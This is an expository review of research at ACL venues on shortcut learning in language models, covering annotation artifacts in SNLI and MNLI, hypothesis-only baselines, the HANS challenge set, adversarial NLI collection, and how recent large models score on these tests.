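# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in language models: the research at Association for Computational Linguistics venues

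## The inference task and the label clues in its datasets

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when some incidental pattern in that data is absent. Such a pattern is called a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the correct label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned these positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance once the objects moved.

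Much of the evidence on shortcuts in language models comes from the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and the Findings volumes.

The early papers mainly study natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

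Those sentences come from the instructions for the roughly 2,500 crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) who helped build the dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker read a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure to build MNLI, or MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. Its "matched" test set covers the five genres in the training data, and its "mismatched" set covers the other five.

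Researchers took high accuracy on held-out examples, those kept back from training, as a sign of understanding. Williams and colleagues argued that the only hard problem in NLI is extracting the meaning of sentences, including their quantifiers, tenses and ambiguities. By then the best systems were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI. But workers wrote the held-out hypotheses in the same exercise as the training ones, so a rule that exploits the workers' habits is also accurate on the held-out examples.

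### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked for such a rule in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, a short paper at NAACL 2018. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Always guessing the most common label is right about 35% of the time on SNLI and MNLI, and fastText could do no better if the hypothesis alone carried no information about the label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MNLI's matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Two other classifiers gave similar results. Researchers now call a model that is given only part of the input a partial-input baseline.

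The classifier lost less than two points on the mismatched set, where the premises came from new genres. This is consistent with the patterns coming from how the workers wrote rather than what they wrote about. Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts, which are regularities that annotators leave in a dataset through the way they write or label the examples.

Clues to contradiction include negation ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"), "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a caption, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add something plausible that the premise does not imply, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative, a purpose or a cause. Length is also a clue,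 since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Several clues probably come from the dog example in SNLI's instructions. Its entailed sentence omits the number of dogs and contains "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence adds the purpose "to catch a stick". This remains an inference, because nobody reran the collection with a different example. MNLI gives it some support. Its workers saw other examples, and its strongest entailment words are "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various", none of which relate to the outdoors. Negation still marks contradiction in MNLI, which suggests that people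 tend to use negation to write contradictions whatever example they read.

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

If a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 90 of them labelled contradiction, 5 entailment and 5 neutral, in a dataset where each label covers a third of the examples, the probability of contradiction given the word is 0.90 instead of 0.33. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.7, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.99. A word with nine contradictions in ten occurrences gets the same score, although a few such counts will arise by chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Add-100 smoothing deals with this by adding 100 to each word's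 count with each label. The first word then has 190 contradictions out of 400, a share of 0.475, and its PMI falls to 0.35. The PMI of the ten-occurrence word falls to 0.05, while that of a word with 9,000 contradictions in 10,000 occurrences falls only to 0.97. The smoothed ranking therefore favours words that are both strongly associated with one label and common enough to help a classifier.

Even so, none of SNLI's top five contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The 67% comes from many small clues.

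Some of these clues may not be spurious. "Animal" is more general than "dog", and "not" often reverses what follows from a sentence. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats negation in NLI as spurious because its link with contradiction holds in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the true label from features that the label partly depends on, and considers the second kind more common in language tasks. Negation is of the second kind, so a model cannot ignore it as it should an irrelevant feature. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) adds that nearly every word will correlate with some label, so only knowledge of the domain can pick out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability.

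### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then tested how the clues affected models that received both sentences. They divided each test set into the examples fastText had classified correctly ("Easy") and the rest ("Hard"), and retrained three strong NLI models of the time on the original training data. The best of them, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On MNLI's matched set, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

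DIIN's 72.7% on the Hard examples is also evidence that it did not rely only on label clues. The clues that fastText picked up lead to a wrong label on every Hard example, so a model that followed only those clues would score zero. A model that avoided fastText's answer and chose at random between the other two labels would score 50%. DIIN must have used other information, most likely from the premise. Subtler clues in the hypothesis could explain a little of its score, but there are not many of them. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained BERT, a much stronger model than fastText, on SNLI hypotheses alone and reached 70.1%, which is 16 points below DIIN's overall score.

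Easy examples may also be simpler inferences, so the 21-point gap between Easy and Hard does not measure how much DIIN relied on clues. Replacing "dog" with "animal," for example, both leaves a clue and makes a simple entailment.

Deleting the Easy examples would not repair the data. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels instead. The problem is how often a word appears with each label, not an error in any single example.

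### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) extended the test to ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They trained InferSent, a neural model that did well on SNLI, with only the hypothesis as input. On six of the datasets, it did better than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Commonest label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
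|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates about a participant in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | Premise with a word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
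| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rule-based rewriting of sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The model makes its largest relative gains over always guessing the most common label on the two datasets whose workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Its score is double that baseline on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MNLI, compared with about a third higher on SPR. In the SNLI sample that Poliak and colleagues examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and three of the ten words most indicative of contradiction were forms of "sleep". Other datasets contain different clues to the label. In FN+, automatic word replacement produced sentences such as "That is the road the system works", and bad grammar became a sign of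 non-entailment. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical.

In SPR, by contrast, the model could use knowledge about the world. The hypotheses state, for instance, that some participant in an event was sentient. The model labelled "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" correctly without a premise, because experts generally are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues decline to call this simply an error. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from crowd workers' habits, careless generation of examples or ordinary background knowledge, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

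Some artifacts also carry over from one dataset to another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on one dataset and tested it on others, measuring the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The SNLI model scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on MNLI, 0.63 on SICK and 0.51 on JOCI. The MNLI model scored 0.46 on JOCI, below chance, so the clues it had learned were misleading there. A model trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI therefore keeps part of the advantage it gets from artifacts, even though the test data are new.

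### Whether full models use the clues

A partial-input baseline is trained on only one of the two sentences, so it has to rely on the label clues in that sentence. A model trained on both sentences can also use the relation between them, so a separate test is needed to show whether it relies on the clues.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (NAACL 2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether NLI models use the premise. They took SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and whose hypotheses therefore probably contained label clues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one contradiction, the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the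 new premise, she is on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old answer every time and score zero.

They edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each change of label, and tested RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, trained on both sentences. It was right 76% to 90% of the time in five of the six groups, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. That is well below the rest even with only 50 examples, and one would expect a clue to linger in this group because the added detail that marks a hypothesis as neutral is still there after the new premise confirms it. The average over the six groups is 73%, against 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, though some of that loss may come from the hand-written premises being unusual. The title's "they don't" is too strong for these figures, since the model mostly follows the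 premise and only sometimes the clue.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a test of whether models use the premise. They replaced each premise with a random one from another example, which should turn "entailment" or "contradiction" into "neutral", and counted how often a model's answer changed. Twelve models trained on MNLI changed their answers in 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. Models trained on RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the full models were almost perfectly attentive even though partial-input baselines are very strong, so a strong baseline was a poor guide to the full model's behavior.

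The two studies barely overlap, so they do not contradict each other. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because two random photo captions about "a man" often contradict each other, and "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. They also acknowledge that their test would not catch a model that judges entailment by counting shared words. Such a model would pass because random pairs share few words, but it would fail on HANS, a test set designed to expose that rule.

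### When the baseline finds nothing

Feng and colleagues showed at ACL 2019 that a dataset can be solved by a shortcut even when partial-input baselines fail on it. Dataset builders had begun to treat such failures as proof that a dataset was difficult. The researchers built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with D means neutral, A with F means contradiction, and so on through nine combinations. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone reveals the label. A model given both sentences can predict every label from the code words without understanding the rest of the text.

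Real data has milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT one more word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so adding the word eliminated 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of the corrected examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". No person would infer a contradiction from that, but people in captions smile at cameras, and the training set contains similar pairs labeled "contradiction".

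The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were selected because they fooled a set of simple classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

### Current uses

Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, which answer from a prompt and need no training on the dataset. In their ACL paper *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models from 2023 only the answer choices of multiple-choice questions. Across three widely used benchmarks, the models did better than always guessing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the writing style may reveal which answer is right.

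Balepur and colleagues then looked for the cause. To test for memorization, they gave the models the question with four identical or blank options, which only a model that had memorized the answer key could get right. Accuracy stayed near the baseline. They also had the models judge each option in isolation. On the science benchmark ARC and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models were comparing options. Finally, they asked each model to guess the missing question and answer its own guess. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing from the options directly. In 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and reached the right answer, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original. Reconstructing a question from its answers is much more sophisticated than spotting the word "nobody", but it explains only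 part of the score, and a benchmark that allows it still doesn't measure what its builders intended.

Researchers continue to apply the method to new kinds of data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses it on language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. The paper repeats the old caution that a successful baseline shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model uses it. To test whether a model does, the paper moves the cue within a run while leaving the agent's error where it was.

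*JustLogic*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents a computer-generated test of deduction that shows both the failure Feng and colleagues warned about and a way to correct for it. Each item gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model answers true, false or uncertain. A simple classifier trained on the statements alone scored 63.2%, where chance is 33.3%, because the generator adds phrases such as "It is not true that" to nearly all true and false statements but to only 38% of uncertain ones. The original check did not detect this clue. It tested GPT-4 without the premises, and GPT-4 scored 33.7%, but it had only a few sample items from which to learn the dataset's patterns.

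Another clue appears only when a statement is compared with the paragraph of premises. True and false statements repeat a proposition from the premises, but uncertain ones do not. A rule that answers "uncertain" when the wording does not overlap, and otherwise looks for a negating phrase to choose between true and false, scores 71.8% without any reasoning, higher than six of the ten language models compared.

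In the latest version of their paper, Chen and colleagues rescored every model on the items that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5, the strongest, fell from 88.8% to 83.2%, and Llama3-70B fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. GPT-5.5's lead grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, so the clue had inflated the weaker model's score more. People did slightly better on these items than on the whole test. The drops do not prove that the models were counting shared words, because the correct answer to most of these items is "true" or "false", and weaker models overuse "uncertain" anyway. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" on 68% of all items, when it was correct for 35%.

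## Test sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

To check for a shortcut that compares the two sentences, such as counting the words they share, researchers build a challenge set, a test set on which that shortcut gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set for NLI.

### Three rules that usually work

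HANS targets three rules, or heuristics, that lead a model to answer "entailment" from the form of the sentences alone.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" whenever | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
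| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. "The artist slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it is also an unbroken run of the premise's words and adds no new ones. "The actor danced" is an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because "the actor" belongs to the phrase "near the actor" and the subject of "danced" is the doctor.

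In MNLI's training data these rules are usually right. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies, although only a third of all MNLI examples are entailments. The subsequence rule (1,274 to 72) and the constituent rule (1,004 to 58) are right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions to lexical overlap are 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples, so a model that gets them all wrong is barely penalized in training. In 133 of them, the premise also contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right and still keep the overlap rule by learning a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis drops a negation.

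The strict form of the rule applies to only 0.6% of the training data, so a model probably learns a looser one, such as treating more overlap as stronger evidence of entailment. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would encourage this. Workers tend to reuse the premise's words when they write a hypothesis, which leaves an annotation artifact in the relation between the two sentences rather than in the hypothesis alone.

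They wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence frame with empty slots, such as "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]". A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times to produce 30,000 examples. The lexical overlap examples exclude unbroken runs of words, and the subsequence examples exclude complete grammatical units, so no example counts towards two heuristics.

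McCoy and colleagues used two controls to keep the test fair. First, almost any noun in the vocabulary makes sense as the subject or object of any verb. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise, because books don't read. Second, they used verbs that can take more than one kind of object only if those verbs appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in every grammatical pattern the template needs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if "believed" appeared in its training data only with a noun as its object.

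HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because people could reasonably call some sentence pairs either neutral or a contradiction. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. A model trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

### Four models and two groups of people

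McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical parse. BERT was trained on a very large body of text before MNLI. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
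|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models labeled nearly every example "entailment". Nine of their twelve scores on non-entailed examples are below 10%. A coin flip would score 50%, and guessing evenly among MNLI's three labels would score 67%, since two of the three count as correct.

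BERT's accuracy varied with the type of sentence. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and on about half of the pairs involving clauses that follow words such as "if" and "unless". It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

People find some of these sentences hard too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists unfamiliar with the dataset averaged 97%. The 76% is somewhat inflated because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 workers for failing simple control questions. The remaining workers were about equally accurate on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Their mistakes therefore do not seem to come from an overlap rule, which would have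 caused nearly all the errors to fall on non-entailed examples.

### Missing grammar or missing examples

McCoy and colleagues think BERT had probably learned to tell subjects from objects, even though it scored 0% on sentences that swapped them. They cite a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires the distinction. They think BERT had the grammatical information but training on MNLI did little to teach it to use that information.

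To test whether the training data caused the failures, McCoy et al. added 30,000 new examples, built from the same 30 templates as HANS, to MNLI and retrained all four models. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap examples, as expected for a model that does not use word order. BERT's MNLI score hardly changed.

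To test whether the models had just memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 sentence types out of the added data and testing on those six. BERT scored above 80% on seven of the 15 non-entailed types and below 20% on five. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100% even though the added data contained no swaps, while its accuracy on non-entailed conjunctions, the "actor and the doctor" type, fell from 39% to 8%.

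Training examples added to remove one shortcut can introduce another. BERT trained on MNLI alone was right on 100% of entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". In one experiment, the added data contained non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, and BERT's score on the entailed passives dropped to 0%. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, because every passive premise in the added data had that label.

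The augmented BERT also improved on a separate set of comparisons written by other researchers, with sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Its accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so what BERT learned may be partly specific to short sentences.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far less data to test whether BERT lacks the relevant grammar or represents it but fails to apply it. If BERT already represents the grammar, a few examples of one construction should also help with others, whereas a model without it would need examples of each construction. They swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI, pairing "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos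 contain this small collection" and labelling the pair as not entailed.

Adding 1,215 such pairs, about 0.4% of the size of the training set, raised BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples from 28% to 73% and left its MNLI score at 84%. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added data did not contain, from 33% to 83% on one type with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on one with prepositional phrases. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on grammatical information in the added sentences.

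Some of the gain may be a general shift away from answering "entailment", since accuracy on the entailed overlap examples fell. But the shift was uneven. Accuracy on non-entailed passives reached only 13%, and the examples aimed at the subsequence rule improved much less than the overlap examples. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had most of the relevant grammar but may not have represented passives well enough for a little extra training to work.

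Adding training examples that fit the overlap rule can make a model worse on these test sentences. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then trained it further on NLI examples written by another copy of the same model. They expected these examples to make the model rely more on the overlap rule. Full overlap was more common in the synthetic data, at 3.9% of entailed examples compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But the rule was right about as often as in MNLI (92% against 90%), and HANS scores did not consistently fall. When they selected the synthetic data so that every entailed example had full overlap and no other example did, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap examples in HANS dropped towards zero. How reliably overlap predicts the label seems to matter more than how often it occurs.

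### The same model trained a hundred times

BERT's 0% on swaps in the original paper came from one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
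|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0 | 19 | 66 |

On MNLI, any two of the 100 models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Yet on subject-object swaps, one model failed completely while another did moderately well. The original 0% was bad luck, but the broader finding still holds, since even the best model was barely above chance on non-entailed overlap examples.

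McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the models that do better on the overlap examples and those that do worse lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of weight settings with low error, surrounded by settings with higher error. The two groups therefore seem to have reached different solutions, rather than noisier and cleaner versions of the same one.

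Held-out MNLI accuracy doesn't show which kind of model a developer has. The variation also makes it hard to evaluate debiasing methods on HANS, because an apparent improvement from one run may be luck. *UNMASK* (2026), which still uses BERT and HANS to evaluate such a method, reports 54.3% accuracy on non-entailed overlap examples, plus or minus 18.9 points over three runs.

### Behaviour and mechanism

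HANS covers 30 sentence types with a small vocabulary, so a model that passes could still fail on other constructions. The experiments that withheld sentence types from training suggest that a model trained on templates like those in HANS would often fail this way.

Low scores also don't identify the rule a model follows. Because the heuristics are nested, a model that only counts shared words fails all three groups, so its failures on the constituent examples don't show whether it represents constituents. DA must be such a model, since it cannot see word order. Every HANS example also has full overlap, so the test cannot distinguish a model that responds to overlap from one that answers "entailment" to any short, unusual sentence about lawyers and actors. MNLI provides some evidence that models respond to overlap. All 100 BERT models got the same 526 development examples wrong, and these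 included some examples in ordinary prose that had high overlap but were not entailed.

A high score on the non-entailed half of HANS can also mislead. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave BERT each sentence together with a diagram of its meaning, written out as text. The model answered "non-entailment" on about 87% of the examples, but its overall accuracy was 47%. Those figures imply an accuracy of roughly 84% on the non-entailed half and 10% on the entailed half. Judged on the non-entailed half alone, the model would seem to have overcome the overlap shortcut, but it had only switched its default answer from "entailment" to "non-entailment".

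### HANS scores of large language models

At first, making language models larger was not enough to solve HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that the test was challenging for a model with 530 billion parameters. The model did clearly better when the examples in its prompt came from the same distribution as the test questions.

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on 3,000 HANS examples for each heuristic. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of these models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

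| Model | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.9 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
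| Llama-3-8B | 84.3 | 88.3 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 48.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.3 | 99.7 | 83.9 | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 |

GPT-4 largely overcame the overlap problem but still made a fair number of mistakes on the subsequence and constituent heuristics. On those two, Llama-2-13B behaved much like the models of 2019. Mistral-7B nearly matched GPT-4 on non-entailed examples but was close to chance on entailed ones, so it tended to answer "non-entailment". The larger of the two Llama-3 models did no better than the smaller one on the constituent examples.

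Worked examples in the prompt often lowered accuracy. With three examples from MNLI, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on non-entailed overlap, while its score on entailed overlap rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model picked up biases from the examples. But few MNLI pairs have full overlap, so three random ones are unlikely to have demonstrated the overlap rule. The examples may instead have made the model more likely to answer "entailment". With examples from the shortcut datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 90.3% on non-entailed overlap.

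Researchers disagree about whether chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, helps. Yuan and colleagues found that it generally reduced shortcut use. Llama-2-13B's score on non-entailed constituents rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, and GPT-4's rose from 80% to 94%, although GPT-4 lost 12 points on subsequences. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) found the opposite for most models. Given eight MNLI examples, GPT-4 scored 94%, 48% and 49% on the three non-entailed sets without written reasoning and 92%, 46% and 35% with it. Each score rests on only 100 questions, so the small differences mean little, but other models' scores fell much further.

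Differences in the prompts may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues asked for a free step-by-step analysis and one of three labels. The 2023 study asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true", and its worked examples listed the grammatical role of each main word without explaining how those roles affect the answer. A model's written reasoning can also just restate the shortcut. For example, Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini-Pro the sentence "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked whether the professor recommended the bankers. The model wrote that the two statements were syntactically identical and answered "entailment".

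Min, Yang and Wein found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS as a whole and 91% on MNLI. Its HANS score is lower than the older GPT-4's average of about 90% across the six sets in the table, probably another effect of the prompt, since they asked for a plain yes or no. Searches found no HANS scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether these sentences still mislead current models. A high score on the original 30,000 would not settle the question, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and could be in their training data. New templates with a different vocabulary would be a better test.

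## Examples written to fool a model, and attempts to remove shortcuts

Researchers who build a challenge set such as HANS have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it. In *Adversarial NLI*, published at ACL 2020, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead paid crowd workers to find a model's weaknesses by trial and error. This method is called adversarial data collection, and the resulting dataset is called ANLI.

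### Writing until the model errs

A writer receives a passage as the premise and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that should have that label. The writer immediately sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, the writer explains what may have misled it, and two other people check the label, with a third to break a tie. The researchers drop examples on which the writer and the checkers still disagree.

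In one example from the second round, the passage defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer needed a contradiction and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment". Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer. The third chose "neutral", perhaps because the passage doesn't explicitly state that a melee weapon is useless at a distance.

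After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and started again with new passages. The training data include hypotheses that failed to fool the model, but the test sets contain only those confirmed to have fooled it.

| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Training examples | Confirmed errors (% of hypotheses) | Mean tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
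| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.33 | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.07 | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.60 | 6.4 |

The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, while the rate on Wikipedia passages fell to 6.92%. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. As the model improved, more of its apparent errors were cases where the writer's label was wrong or debatable.

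### A near-tie with the hypothesis-only model

Nie and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They also trained a partial-input baseline on the hypotheses alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Both sentences | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 71.4 |
| MNLI (matched) | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
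| ANLI round 3 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the premise adds only 2.6 and 1.6 points, which could be due to chance because the test sets have only 1,000 and 1,200 examples.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test examples were very hard or that the training examples were poor. To check the training examples, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored about 86% on MNLI, matching BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together are almost six times larger than ANLI. They concluded that the tests were too hard for the best models of the time to beat a guess based on the hypothesis alone.

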